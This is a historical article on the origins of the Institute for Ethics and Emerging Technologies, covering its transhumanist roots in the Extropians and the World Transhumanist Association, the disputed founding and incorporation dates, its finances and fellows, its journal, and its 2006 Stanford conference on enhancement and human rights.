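# The founding and early years of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies

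## What movement did the institute come from?

The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) is a small nonprofit think tank that studies how people ought to use new technology to extend human abilities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the sociologist and bioethicist James Hughes founded it while they led the World Transhumanist Association (WTA), an international membership body. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) dates the institute to 2004, about sixteen years after the transhumanist movement began to organise.

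Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, disease and restricted intelligence. Its practical core is human enhancement, the use of drugs, genetics, implants or other technology to improve human capacities beyond what healing illness requires. Some of the methods Bostrom lists, such as drugs that improve memory and the genetic testing of embryos, were already in use in 2005 or close to it. Others were and still are speculative, such as molecular nanotechnology, which would build objects atom by atom, and "uploading", the transfer of a mind to a computer. He adds that transhumanism does not depend on the speculative methods working. Transhumanists use the word "posthuman" for a future being with a far longer life and far greater mental powers than any present human.

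### The Extropians

The organised movement started in California. Max More (formerly Max O'Connor), a British philosophy graduate, launched the magazine *Extropy* with Tom Morrow in 1988. They founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They meant "extropy" as the opposite of entropy. Max More also wrote what Bostrom regards as the first definition of transhumanism in its modern sense.

The most detailed account of the group's politics comes from an opponent, Hughes (2002). *The Politics of Transhumanism*, which he first prepared for an academic meeting in November 2001, sets out the five "Extropian Principles" of the early 1990s. Four concern growth, self-improvement, optimism and technology. The fifth, "spontaneous order", was political. Hughes traces it to the economist Friedrich Hayek and the novelist Ayn Rand, and summarizes it as the belief that a market without a state creates free and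 dynamic order while the state destroys it. The magazine ran an essay on privately produced law. Hughes had reasons to portray the Extropians as extreme, but Bostrom, who was on much better terms with them, also writes of a "clear libertarian flavor", and in a poll of the group's email community in early 2002, 56% called themselves libertarian or anarchist. More than 80% were men, and more than half were under thirty.

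Most of these people never met, but knew one another through a mailing list that began in 1991 and drew thousands of subscribers. Many of them expected a "Singularity", a sudden break in history that most believers thought would come from computing or artificial intelligence, from medicine or from nanotechnology. A singularitarian is someone who treats the arrival of self-improving machine intelligence as the central event to prepare for. Respondents to the 2002 poll expected the next radical upheaval in 2017, on average. Hughes thought the idea of a Singularity suited libertarians because it required no collective action. If the break was coming anyway, they didn't need to win elections or persuade a health ministry, only to keep up with the technology themselves.

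In 2000 More replaced the principle of "spontaneous order" with "open society", which favours the rule of law and opposes authoritarian control. He also denied that extropianism had to be libertarian. The 2002 poll suggests that most of his readers had not changed their views as he had.

### A broader association

By then transhumanists had a rival organization. On 2 February 1998 Bostrom (1998), a graduate student at the London School of Economics, told fellow transhumanists in an email, *Announcement*, that a World Transhumanist Association was ready for members. Its stated aim was "turning transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline". The association planned to publish a *Journal of Transhumanism*, hold conferences and make the public aware of the benefits "but also the risks" of enhancement. Membership was free, and the website was under construction.

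Bostrom's co-founder was David Pearce, a British utilitarian thinker who wanted to use biotechnology to abolish suffering in humans and animals. In *Interview with Nick Bostrom and David Pearce* (Lomeña, 2007), Pearce recalled that they met after Bostrom emailed him objections to his manifesto, and that Bostrom then had some difficulty convincing him that he was a transhumanist.

Bostrom later said the founders started something new because they wanted one organisation for transhumanists of every political view, and a more mature and academically respectable transhumanism, free of the "cultishness" that some critics saw in the earlier gatherings. Hughes dates the association to 1997, and *The Next Digital Divide* (Ford, 2005) gives the same year and counts Hughes among the founders. Bostrom's email is better evidence on both points because he wrote it at the time. It gives the year as 1998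 and does not name Hughes. It also mentions earlier "discussions", which may be where the 1997 date comes from.

The two founding documents, a Transhumanist Declaration and a long list of frequently asked questions, show how much the new group differed from the old one. The Declaration acknowledged that advanced technology might wipe out intelligent life, called for "a social order where responsible decisions can be implemented", and backed no party or platform. The question list, on which more than fifty people commented, conceded that enhancement might at first go only to the rich. It argued that banning enhancement for that reason would be a mistake, but that a society that found the gap unacceptable could redistribute wealth, for instance by covering genetic enhancements under social security. An early issue of *Extropy* would probably not have included that suggestion.

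The WTA was barely an organisation for its first few years. That changed after Bostrom, then teaching at Yale, met in 2001 with Hughes, who taught at Trinity College in Connecticut, and Mark Walker, the Toronto philosopher who edited the journal. The association adopted a constitution, incorporated in Connecticut and renamed its journal the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. Hughes (2002), in *WTA Officers and Membership*, announced the first officers on 20 January: Bostrom as chair, Eugene Leitl as vice-chair, Hughes as secretary, Mike Treder as treasurer and Walker as publications director. Pearce, Ziana Astralos, the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, sat on the board without specific roles. Full members would pay $25 a year, or $10 if they were students, unemployed, retired or living in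 the developing world.

This was an interim board. The first full election followed in May 2002, when fifteen candidates from six countries stood for ten seats. Yudkowsky (2002) relayed the results in *News of the World Transhumanist Association*. Bostrom, Hughes, Walker, Treder, Astralos and Yudkowsky kept their places, and four newcomers joined them, including Hal Finney, a software designer and an Extropian. Pearce, Sandberg and Leitl were not among the ten. The association grew modestly. Hughes counted 1,500 "basic members" in 2002, and Bostrom counted about 3,000 members in 2005. Pearce said that the association took off only once Hughes had agreed to become secretary.

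### Libertarians and the left

Hughes had belonged to the Democratic Socialists of America since 1980. He announced the January 2002 officers partly because, he wrote, some people "continue to conflate my views with those of the WTA". The confusion was understandable, since in *The Politics of Transhumanism* he had described the movement as a product of white, male, affluent American internet culture and told it to distance itself from its "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" if it wanted a mass following.

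He also had a practical worry about reputation. In 2000 he had exposed a neo-Nazi site that called itself transhumanist and had joined a ring of linked transhumanist websites. Members argued over whether to expel it, and the owner disbanded the ring rather than decide. The WTA voted in early 2002 to declare doctrines of racial supremacy incompatible with transhumanism.

Hughes called his alternative "democratic transhumanism", a social-democratic version in which the state regulates enhancement for safety and makes it available to everyone. He published an essay under that title in April 2002 and a book, *Citizen Cyborg*, in 2004. In the essay, which the institute later put on its site as *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*, he predicted that attitudes to biotechnology would form a new political axis alongside the old left and right. He compared the activists of his day to the socialists of 1864,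 when Marx helped found the International Workingmen's Association and no mass party yet existed. Hughes and his allies later preferred the label "technoprogressive", which the IEET uses for itself.

He made the case most plainly in a late 2004 conversation with the futurist Jamais Cascio, to which Ford directed readers. Hughes argued that people who want to become cleverer can take a pill, but they also need good books, a solid education, a free press, a stable economy and a drug regulator to make sure the pill does not give them dementia in five years. He said long life also depends on social conditions, because the great gains of the twentieth century came more from social measures such as the control of infectious disease than from medical technology. Governments would have to fund risky research on ageing because companies would not. And one disaster like thalidomide, the drug that caused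 birth defects around 1960, could turn the public against the whole enterprise. A libertarian could accept much of this, but not leaving the decisions to a vote.

Ronald Bailey, science correspondent of the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, made this complaint in *Trans-Human Expressway*, a review of *Citizen Cyborg*. He praised Hughes's account of the technology but accused him of "fetishizing democratic decision-making". Bailey argued that questions about birth, death and the meaning of life belong to the private sphere and that majorities should not decide them. As evidence, he noted that Germany, Austria and Norway banned the creation of embryonic stem cell lines and Britain outlawed some kinds of embryo testing, while private research of this sort remained legal in the United States. He also pointed out that the American officials who had ordered tens of thousands of sterilisations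 in the twentieth century answered to elected legislatures.

Hughes had a partial answer. He told Cascio that control over one's own body and mind is a basic right, that such rights should override other people's revulsion, and that courts should overturn referendums that violate them. Hughes and Bailey were therefore closer on prohibition than the review suggests. They remained far apart on money and regulation, because Hughes wanted public funding, universal access and a United Nations with the power to levy taxes and police technology. Bailey was still pressing the objection in 2009, in a workshop paper that Dvorsky reported on the IEET's site.

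Hughes surveyed WTA members in 2003, 2005 and 2007, and later wrote that the left, his own side, had outnumbered conservatives and libertarians by two to one. *Politics of the WTA* (Hughes, 2006) gives less lopsided numbers for the first two surveys. All the left-of-centre labels, from "US-style liberal" to "communist", add up to 35% in 2003 and 38% in 2005. Libertarians and conservatives together come to 27% and 24%, which makes the ratios about 1.3 and 1.6 to one. The 2005 ratio passes two to one only if one leaves out the "European liberals", whom Hughes had grouped with the libertarians. His purpose in 2006 was also the reverse of his later one. He was answering a charge that the WTA was a socialist body, and he stressed that left-wingers made up less than 40% of it. More than a third of members were moderates, had no politics or chose some other label. The safest reading is that the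 left was the largest camp in those two surveys but not a majority.

The membership was still mostly male. Reynolds (2008), in *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, a hostile comment on the third survey, noted that 90% of respondents were men.

### Opponents, and the search for academic allies

The association was developing as its opponents gained official standing. President George W. Bush had named the ethicist Leon Kass to chair the President's Council on Bioethics. Kass held that strong repugnance can be a guide in ethics. Hughes called this the "yuck factor" and did not consider it an argument. The council also included the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, whose book *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) warned against genetic engineering. Transhumanists called such critics "bio-Luddites" or bioconservatives, meaning people who would ban or tightly restrict some biotechnologies, especially those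 for human enhancement.

Some of them were conservative only in this sense. In 2002 the left-leaning bioethicists George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi proposed an international treaty to prohibit cloning and inheritable genetic changes. They feared that posthumans would see ordinary people as fit for slavery or slaughter, or that ordinary people would strike first. In a passage that Bailey quoted in Reason's *Transhumanism*, they wrote that a "predictable potential for genocide" made species-altering experiments potential weapons of mass destruction. The environmentalist Bill McKibben asked, "What is it we're not intelligent enough to do now?" and said that hunger, for example, comes from how people share things.

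The WTA could not easily answer a presidential council and professors of health law through a mailing list of enthusiasts, but its annual TransVision conference offered a way to meet such people in an academic setting. The first North American edition, "The Adaptable Human Body: Transhumanism and Bioethics in the 21st Century", took place at Yale University on 27–29 June 2003. The programme, posted in April (Hughes 2003, *Papers at Transvision 2003 USA, June 27-29, Yale*), reads much like that of an ordinary bioethics meeting. A fellow of the American Medical Association's ethics institute was to speak on the legal boundaries of personhood, and the historian Alice Dreger on how doctors and society had treated people with unusual anatomies. Annas himself agreed to debate Gregory Stock, a champion of genetic enhancement from the University of California, Los Angeles. Bostrom's paper was about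 dignity, the opponents' favourite word. He argued that using technology to develop ourselves in line with our ideals is part of what makes us human, and that people should be ready to extend dignity to posthumans.

*Cyborg Liberation Front* (Baard, 2003), a report for the *Village Voice*, put the attendance at 160. An account on the website of the Center for Genetics and Society, a critic of human genetic modification, gives about 130 and describes the event as an attempt to promote transhumanism among mainstream scholars. A bioethics working group at Yale hosted the meeting, which gave it some respectability, though Hughes appears to have belonged to that group, at least by the following year. "We used to be a subculture and now we're becoming a movement," Hughes told Baard. Academics did attend, but it is less clear that anyone changed their mind. Baard found the opening debate "oddly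 perfunctory", since the audience already took the posthuman future to be inevitable, and a neuroscientist at Georgia Tech told him that some transhumanists were "pretty far out of touch" with what laboratories could do.

The next year's conference, in Toronto in early August 2004, drew some 125 people, according to *The Transhumans Are Coming!* (Bailey, 2004). Aubrey de Grey, a Cambridge theorist of ageing, gave even odds of effectively reversing ageing within 25 years. Walker raised a bioethicist's question, whether parents might select embryos for genes that favour honesty and kindness. Bailey also describes the inventor Steve Mann, who filmed shop security guards through his computerised goggles, and the performance artist Stelarc, who had once hung from hooks through his skin. His report suggests that the Toronto conference was closer than the Yale one to the movement's older mix of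 scholarship and spectacle.

Fukuyama's best-known attack appeared within weeks. *Foreign Policy* had asked eight writers to name the world's most dangerous idea, and Fukuyama (2004), in *Transhumanism*, chose transhumanism. He thought the danger lay in how reasonable each small step would look, though he admitted the temptation to dismiss the movement's followers as "some sort of odd cult" and mocked a press release about "Cyborg Thinkers". His main concern was equality. He argued that equal rights rest on the belief that all people share a human essence beneath their differences, and that enhancement would alter that essence, especially harming poor countries that could not afford it. He added that good and bad traits depend on each other (without jealousy, he argued, there would be no love), so nobody could foresee what removing one trait would do to the rest.

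Bailey replied that political equality had never depended on biology. Tyranny and slavery were common when everyone was unenhanced, and liberal law already applies to the brilliant and the stupid alike. This answers the point about rights better than the point about access. Bailey assumed enhancements would become cheap enough for nearly everyone who wanted them, while Hughes would have wanted a public health service to pay. Bostrom, by then at Oxford, also wrote an answer, *Transhumanism* (2004), with a short version for *Foreign Policy* and the full text for the online magazine *Betterhumans*.

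## When, where and in what legal form was it set up?

Bostrom and Hughes founded the institute in 2004 or 2005, at about the time of this exchange with Fukuyama. Hughes has given both years. The incorporation and the tax exemption probably came later than 2004, although short accounts of the institute often say that the two men incorporated it that year as a tax-exempt charity. Those accounts treat the founding, the incorporation and the tax exemption as a single event.

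### 2004 or 2005?

The oldest documents support 2004 as the founding year. Bostrom, one of the two founders, gave that year in his 2005 history of transhumanism. The IEET (2005) also gave it in a newsletter of 30 October, for which Hughes, the other founder, wrote the opening letter. Both publications appeared within about two years of the event, when a mistake about the year was unlikely. Idealist's *Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies*, a profile on a listings site for charities and volunteers, also gives 2004, but it adds little evidence because its wording is so close to the newsletter's that the institute probably supplied it.

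The newsletter also announces the institute's fellows for 2005–2006, five of them new, and welcomes "the return" of seven others. The institute must therefore have had fellows in an earlier term. If that term also ran from autumn to autumn, it began in 2004.

A radio interview also suggests that the institute began in 2004. Hughes presented a weekly programme, and the page for one episode, IEET's *Technoprogressives (parts 1 & 2)* (2005), carries the date 8 January 2005 and introduces the guest, Dale Carrico, as the institute's Human Rights fellow. If Carrico already held that title, someone must have arranged it in 2004. But the page also has the note "Originally broadcast January 2005", so somebody wrote or edited the description afterwards and may have used a title Carrico acquired later. The IEET also put the years 2004–2005 in the copyright line of some lecture slides from October 2005,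 but this is weak evidence because Hughes could have been reusing his own older material.

The evidence for 2005 comes mostly from Hughes. *James J. Hughes CV* lists him as executive director from that year, and he has named 2005 as the founding year in later writing. In a letter published in November 2016, he told supporters that "we started the IEET eleven years ago", which gives 2005, but at the end he thanked them for their support over "the last dozen years", which gives 2004 (IEET, 2016). Both figures were evidently approximate.

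Perhaps he thinks of 2005 as the start because he had little time for the institute before then, even if he and Bostrom agreed to create it in 2004. He had become the WTA's executive director in the spring of 2004, and in his resignation, which the blog post *Leadership changes at the WTA* (2006) reproduces, he wrote that the institute had increasingly drawn his attention "since 2005".

The two dates are easy to reconcile, because a founder can count from the decision to create an organisation, from its first activities or from the filing of its legal papers, and these may be months apart. The activities are the best documented of the three, and nearly all the evidence for them is from 2005. By August of that year the institute was publishing news on its website, including *Treder Forms Task Force to Study Societal Implications of Nanotech* (2005), which names Bostrom as the institute's chair.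 By October it had a newsletter, an assistant director and a call for papers for its first conference. No known announcement, minute or letter from 2004 records the decision to create the institute.

A simple one-year error is also possible. In *Transhumanist Position on Human Germline Genetic Modification*, Hughes (2015) reprinted a statement that the WTA's board had adopted on 24 December 2004, and noted in a footnote that the association's own website dated it to 2005. On balance, 2004 is the better date for the founding, because the statements that support it are the earliest and come from both founders. They were still relying on memory, though of a recent event, and no document from 2004 confirms the date.

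### Incorporation and tax exemption

An American charity is usually set up in two steps. The founders first file incorporation papers with a state, which creates a body that can hold money and sign contracts in its own name. That body then applies to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, for recognition under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Charitable and educational organisations that qualify pay no income tax on their ordinary revenue, and their donors may deduct gifts from taxable income. In exchange, the organisations may not back candidates for office or distribute profits to the people who run them.

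The institute describes itself in the footer of its *Journal of Evolution and Technology* as a tax-exempt 501(c)(3) organisation "registered in the State of Connecticut". The footer has no date for the registration or the tax exemption. Its copyright line reads "20058", apparently a typo for "2005–2008", so the description may be no older than 2008.

The best available date for the incorporation is 2005, which is probable but not proven. Cause IQ's *Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET)*, an entry in a commercial database of nonprofits, lists 2005 as the year the institute was formed. Cause IQ does not explain where the figure comes from. The full version of Form 990, the annual return that larger charities send to the IRS, includes the year of formation, and the institute has filed that form in recent years. If Cause IQ took the year from there, the institute itself supplied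 it, and it is not independent of Hughes's memory. The certificate that the founders filed with Connecticut would settle the date, but neither the institute's website nor the directories reproduce it.

The date of the exemption is better established. A directory page titled *Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies Inc* gives January 2008 as the "ruling date", the month in which the IRS issued its decision. A page of the same title in another directory, Gudsy, lists gifts to the institute as deductible "as of Jan 2008". The two sites almost certainly copied the same IRS list, so they count as one piece of evidence. The date is consistent with the IRS filings that the news organisation ProPublica has collected on its page *Institute For Ethics And Emerging Technologies Inc*. The earliest is for 2008, although ProPublica warns that its older records are limited.

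The first of those directories also gives a third founding year, describing the institute as "Established in January 2008". This cannot be right, since the institute was sending out newsletters in 2005. Software appears to have generated the sentence by turning the ruling date into a founding date. The same paragraph gives November as the end of the institute's financial year, but the data below it give December.

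The institute may have been tax-exempt before the ruling in January 2008, because the IRS can backdate an exemption. An exemption normally runs from the day an organisation was formed if it applies within 27 months of the end of that month, and otherwise from the day it applied. The smallest charities, with receipts of no more than about $5,000 a year, do not have to apply. If the institute incorporated in the last three months of 2005, any application that led to a ruling in January 2008 was in time. If it incorporated in December 2004, it had to apply by the end of March 2007, about nine months before the ruling, which is also possible because the IRS can take months over an application.

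The IRS's decision letter would state the date from which the exemption applied, but the directories do not reproduce that either. Calling the institute a 501(c)(3) organisation in 2006 may therefore have been correct, even though the IRS had not yet ruled. The claim that Bostrom and Hughes incorporated it "in 2004 as a 501(c)(3)" is much harder to defend. They date the founding to 2004, but the incorporation probably followed in 2005, and the IRS recognised the exemption only in 2008.

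### Hartford and Willington

In its early years, the institute's mailing address was Hughes's office at Trinity College. The October 2005 newsletter listed that office, Williams 229B, 300 Summit Street, Hartford, as the contact address for the first conference, with a phone number that also appears on his CV. The journal's footer has the same room, and the Idealist profile has the same street address.

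The tax data list the institute at a different location, in care of James J. Hughes in Willington, a small town north-east of Hartford. The same address appears at the top of Hughes's CV, so on paper the institute was at his own address and its post went to his office.

Hughes had a doctorate in sociology from the University of Chicago, where he had also been assistant director of research at a centre for clinical medical ethics. His main post at Trinity was administrative. He joined the college's Office of Institutional Research and Planning as assistant director in 1999, became associate director in 2001 and ran the office from 2010 to 2015. The office gathered and analysed data about the college. Hughes maintained its database, surveyed students, alumni and staff, and prepared reports on matters such as enrolment and accreditation. From 2000 to 2016 he also taught in the graduate programme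 in public policy, on subjects including health policy, drug policy, infectious diseases and emerging biotechnologies. The newsletter listed only his teaching affiliation, "Public Policy Studies, Trinity College", which was the more natural one for someone inviting papers from lawyers and bioethicists.

Nothing in the newsletter, the journal's footer or the tax data describes Trinity as a sponsor, funder or host of the institute, though a reader could easily have taken this address to mean that the college backed it. The newsletter's still incomplete list of conference co-sponsors names two organisations, neither of them Trinity. Hughes's CV lists the directorship separately from his Trinity posts and places it in Willington. Trinity employed Hughes, and his office served as a mailing address for the institute. There may have been some informal arrangement, but an employee's use of his own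 office is poor evidence of one.

The institute's address later moved with Hughes, who became an associate provost at the University of Massachusetts Boston in 2016. A more recent directory entry, On Think Tanks' *Institute for Ethics & Emerging Technologies*, gives a Boston address and lists no institutional affiliation.

### Money

The institute was very small. For 2008 it filed only the electronic "postcard" that the IRS accepts from small charities, which contains no financial figures. ProPublica labels such filings as receipts of less than $50,000, but the limit in 2008 was $25,000, so the institute's normal income was probably below that. It filed longer returns for 2009 and 2010, but ProPublica gives no figures from them. ProPublica lists no filings for the years before 2008.

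The earliest published figures are for 2011, when the institute took in $46,685, all but $700 of it from contributions, and spent $36,496. It ended the year with net assets of $27,012, including that year's surplus of $10,189. It had therefore started 2011 with about $16,800, which is roughly what it had saved in its first six or seven years. Its spending in 2011 was less than an experienced researcher's salary, and Hughes, who had a full-time job elsewhere, ran it without pay.

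The 2011 figures also date from slightly after the founding period, and may make the institute's finances look stronger than they usually were. For each year from 2012 to 2019 it again filed the postcard return, which was by then open to charities with receipts of up to $50,000. In his 2016 letter Hughes described an organisation "scraping by with a couple of tens of thousands of dollars a year" and admitted that its programme had always been suited to one with a budget of several million. Revenue reached $100,117 in 2020 and $614,974 in 2024.

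## What was it meant to do, and what did it do first?

Bostrom and Hughes founded the institute "to support and promote thinkers examining the social implications" of new science and technology, especially human enhancement, according to its October 2005 newsletter. This modest aim includes no position on whether enhancement is good or who should pay for it.

The IEET does take a view in its later mission statement. In its *2024 Progress Report 2025 Plans* (2024), the institute says it aims to show how new technology can make people in democracies freer, happier and better able to flourish, provided that the technology is safe and "equitably distributed". It calls this view "technoprogressive", and in *Technoprogressive Ideology* it adds that societies should regulate new technologies democratically and then make them available to everyone. This is close to Hughes's democratic transhumanism,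 though the institute leaves out the word "transhumanism".

The label was in use by June 2006, when George Dvorsky, who had organised the 2004 TransVision conference in Toronto, called the institute a "techprogressive think-tank". Hughes used almost the same phrase that November. In the WTA's 2007 survey, 16% of respondents described themselves as technoprogressive.

The wording of the mission statement is harder to date. The Australian philosopher Russell Blackford became editor of the institute's journal in 2008. In an editorial that December, *Celebrating our past, imagining our future*, he described the institute as one that "seeks to contribute to our understanding" of how emerging technologies affect people and societies, and he used nearly the same words in 2014. A neutral description therefore existed alongside the political one for years, perhaps because it suited academic contributors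 better.

### Two organisations and one assistant

Hughes wanted the two organisations to do different jobs. The WTA campaigned and had members and local chapters, while the institute appointed fellows and published their work. In his resignation letter in *Leadership changes at the WTA*, he described the institute as a think tank "that can complement WTA activism". Scholars could accept a fellowship without joining a transhumanist association, which was useful because some fellows did not call themselves transhumanists.

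In practice the institute and the WTA overlapped heavily. Bostrom chaired the institute and had co-founded the WTA, and Hughes was executive director of both. They also shared their only known employee, Marcelo Rinesi. The October 2005 newsletter lists him as editor, and Hughes introduces him there as "our new Assistant Director". Rinesi was finishing the institute's website, but Hughes also had him working "day and night" on three years of unfinished WTA business and contacting the WTA's local activists. A year later Hughes counted him as the WTA's first staff member.

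The newsletter also served both organisations. Hughes invited readers to the institute's first conference, in California, and to the WTA's annual conference in Helsinki, and thanked them for their "promotion of transhumanism". He also endorsed a claim by Aubrey de Grey, a theorist of ageing, that de Grey's research probably saved 100,000 lives a week, and told readers that they were saving lives too. No treatment at the time could reverse human ageing. It was an odd claim for the director of a research institute to endorse, though a movement leader might talk this way to keep up morale.

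In *Tecnologia y Transhumanidad*, a lecture in Madrid in October 2005, the WTA board member Giulio Prisco was more open about how the institute fitted into the movement (Prisco, 2005). His slides carried the institute's copyright line, though many of them presented the WTA, its programmes and the Transhumanist Declaration. One slide, headed "Taking Transhumanism Mainstream", listed ways to do so, with think tanks first, and the next slide introduced the institute. Critics who suspected that the institute was the academic branch of a movement could have cited this lecture.

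In November 2006 Hughes handed the WTA to Prisco, citing his workload. He stayed on as its secretary and kept the institute. He drew no salary from either organisation, and he also had a paid job, a radio programme and a family. He reported that the WTA's active membership had doubled since he took charge in the spring of 2004, to about 3,800 people in more than a hundred countries. But he had not found time for several things, including a professional website, a board of advisers, serious fundraising and registration with the United Nations. He also mentioned "tumultuous arguments" on the WTA's board, which may have made the choice easier.

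The separation did not last. In a December 2006 post, *HETHR Talks (Slowly) Available Online*, Hughes was pleased to be running one international nonprofit instead of two. But in the newsletter *EMERGENCE* (2008), he wrote that he had just spent a busy month on "lots of managerial work" for both.

### The fellows

The institute reappointed seven fellows for 2005–2006: de Grey, Blackford, the futurist Jamais Cascio, the Microsoft engineer Ramez Naam, the WTA's former treasurer Mike Treder, Dale Carrico and Jeff Medina. It also appointed five new ones: Andy Miah, who had written about "cyborg athletes" for the journal; the technology writer Marshall Brain; the media critic Douglas Rushkoff; the Italian sociologist Riccardo Campa; and Wrye Sententia, who helped run the Center for Cognitive Liberty and Ethics, a Californian group that defended people's right to control their own brains.

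The list included writers and advocates as much as scholars. The institute could hardly have paid them all on its small income, but it could give them a title and a website. Hughes expected the new site to speed up the "collection, posting and dissemination" of their writing.

Carrico, the Human Rights fellow, was still taking part in the movement in the spring of 2006. In *Alone With Our Thoughts*, Carrico (2006) announced a talk on people's right to decide what happens to their own minds, to be given at the institute's conference, and discussed "morphological freedom", the freedom to alter one's own body and mind by consent. The motto of his blog was "Using Technology to Deepen Democracy, Using Democracy to Ensure Technology Benefits Us All", which is very nearly the technoprogressive programme. He later broke with organised transhumanism and became a severe critic of it, and he objected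 to transhumanists calling themselves technoprogressive because the word could mislead people about their views. His complaint came from the left, so conservatives were not the only critics who thought the institute's vocabulary hid something. Prisco's slides give the complaint some support, but Hughes had argued for public funding, regulation and universal access under the transhumanist name for years before he adopted the new one, so in his case at least the politics were not a disguise.

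### The journal

The institute's most substantial possession was a journal it took over in November 2004 from the WTA, its previous publisher. Bostrom and Pearce had founded it in 1998 as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. Blackford gave the November 2004 date in 2008 and again in *Transhumanism and The Journal of Evolution and Technology* (2014). Prisco, writing within a year of the change, also dated it to 2004. On an old contents page of the journal, the copyright notice for 2004 names the institute as publisher.

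The transfer is the best evidence that the institute was active in 2004, which supports that year as its founding date. It is not conclusive, because someone could have added the publisher's name later without changing the year.

The journal had changed its name by May 2002, although some accounts also date that change to 2004. *Journal History*, by the editors of what is now the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*, states that the institute took control in November 2004 and renamed it the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. SourceWatch's *Humanity+* says the WTA renamed it that year. But the WTA's bulletin of 20 May 2002, which Yudkowsky relayed, already has a section of news from the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. It also describes Hal Finney as an associate editor of "JoT/JET", using the old and new initials together, which suggests that the change was recent.

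The journal had been small, and its old contents page lists eighteen papers from March 1998 to October 2003. In the first, the roboticist Hans Moravec asked when computer hardware would match the human brain. In the second, the economist Robin Hanson asked what it would take for a singularity to produce explosive economic growth. Bostrom's paper on existential risks, which analysed ways humanity might become extinct, appeared in March 2002. Machine intelligence was therefore an established subject of the journal years before the institute existed. The editors put the long-run acceptance rate at roughly 20% and invite work that mainstream journals "shun as too speculative, radical, or interdisciplinary".

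Hughes was editing the journal by October 2005, and under him the institute used it to raise questions about rights. In a call for papers for a special issue, he asked whether equal rights for "humans, posthumans and machines" made any sense, and how machine intelligences should respond to challenges to their rights. Most of the other topics he suggested were more immediate. They included euthanasia for the terminally ill, whether mentally deteriorating patients should be free to choose early cryonic suspension (freezing in the hope of later revival), and how far the American drug regulator should control supplements and drugs that improve thinking.

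### The Stanford conference

The institute held its first conference, "Human Enhancement Technologies and Human Rights", at Stanford University's law school on 26–28 May 2006. The call for papers, which the IEET (2005) posted the previous November, responded to George Annas and the other bioethicists who wanted a treaty against altering the species. In it, the institute argued that people already claim rights over their own bodies, reproduction and thoughts, and that enhancement is an exercise of those rights, so banning consensual enhancement would threaten human rights more than enhancement itself does.

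The organisers also thought a general right to "technological empowerment" might unite disability activists, would-be parents seeking fertility treatment, transgender people, drug reformers and researchers on ageing in an alliance, since all of them wanted access to some technology. In the call, they also asked what limits enhancement should have, and whether it might create differences between people too great for liberal tolerance and social solidarity to accommodate.

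Hughes (2006), in *IEET Enhancement Conf*, listed Stanford's Center for Law and the Biosciences and its Program in Ethics in Society among the conference's co-sponsors. Dvorsky reported that the university's leaders tried to stop the conference shortly before it opened, and that Henry Greely, the law professor who directed the Center, persuaded them to let it go ahead. Dvorsky is the only source for this account, and he admired the organisers.

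BioEdge's *Upgrading to Human 2.0* puts the attendance at about 150, roughly the same as at the Yale conference three years earlier, but according to Dvorsky the audience was less dominated by young white men. Opponents also spoke, including William Hurlbut, a member of the President's Council on Bioethics, who sat on the opening panel, and Nigel Cameron, a conservative bioethicist.

In Reason's *Human Rights and Human Enhancement*, Ronald Bailey described one of the more careful debates, which was about inheritable genetic changes. Opponents argue that children cannot consent to such changes in advance. The philosopher Fritz Allhoff proposed a test based on Kant, under which a change is permissible only if every future generation would rationally consent to it. To judge this, he used John Rawls's idea of primary goods, things such as health, intelligence and liberty that any rational person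 wants, whatever their other aims. Safe changes that improve health or cognition pass the test, but extra height and blue eyes fail because not everyone would want them.

Martin Gunderson, another philosopher, suggested that permissible changes might be limited to those that strengthen moral capacities such as empathy. Bailey replied that people might refuse to become kinder in a world where others would take advantage of them. He found Allhoff's argument persuasive on consent but thought it conceded too much to fears that parents would abuse the technology. He also pointed out that nobody consents to the genes they are born with. This weakens the objection from consent but does not remove it, because a parent, unlike chance, can be held responsible for a bad result.

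Bostrom gave the closing keynote, titled *Posthuman Dignity and the Rights of Artificial Minds* according to the Future of Humanity Institute, which he had founded at Oxford in 2005. The call for papers had not listed artificial minds among its suggested topics. According to Wesley J. Smith, a hostile listener, Bostrom argued that discriminating against a mind because of what it is made from or how it came into existence is as wrong as discriminating by race. Bostrom told the audience that he was still working out his views on the subject.

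### What the critics made of it

Journalists disagreed about what they had seen. Alexander (2006) wrote that most people had dismissed transhumanists as a comic-book fringe, and added, "No more." William Saletan of *Slate*, quoted in Smith's *Will Saletan and the Transhumanists* (First Things, 2006), compared them to the children who had played Dungeons & Dragons and run the science-fiction club at school. Replying in Reason's *Reporting the "Yuck Factor" on Human Enhancement*, Bailey conceded that some presenters were eccentric but said that Saletan had concentrated on the odd sessions, while most of the conference dealt with questions such as whether parents may ethically enhance their children's health and intelligence. Both men were selective, and Bailey had more reason to emphasize the serious sessions because he was a speaker himself.

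Smith, a senior fellow at the conservative think tank Discovery Institute, wrote the fullest attack, *The Catman Cometh*, in *The Weekly Standard* in June 2006. The title refers to a man, discussed by one speaker, who had altered his face with surgery and tattoos to resemble a cat. Smith called transhumanism "a radical movement emanating from the universities". He had many strange views to draw on. Dvorsky wanted to raise animals to human levels of intelligence, and de Grey ranked research on ageing above access to health care in Africa.

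Smith's serious objection was to Hughes's theory of personhood, which bases rights on self-awareness instead of on being human. Under that theory, a self-aware machine would have rights that some humans lacked. Smith thought this reasoning was already doing harm, and cited the abortion of fetuses with Down's syndrome. He did not expect posthumans ever to exist, but he thought it dangerous to deny that human life has intrinsic value.

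According to SourceWatch's summary, the WTA's "Rights of the Person" campaign bases rights on personhood, sentience and the capacity for morally relevant interests. This partly answers Smith's objection. Sentience is a lower bar than self-awareness, so a newborn baby or a person with a severe mental disability would qualify. A permanently unconscious patient might not, so the objection still applies in that case.

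His claim about the universities is weaker. The movement had started among magazine readers and mailing-list subscribers, and its leaders had spent eight years trying to get into the universities. Academic interest in enhancement clearly had larger sources than the IEET. Smith also noted that the National Institutes of Health had just given Case law school, in Cleveland, $773,000 to study rules for research on genetic enhancement, which was more than sixteen times the institute's income in 2011.

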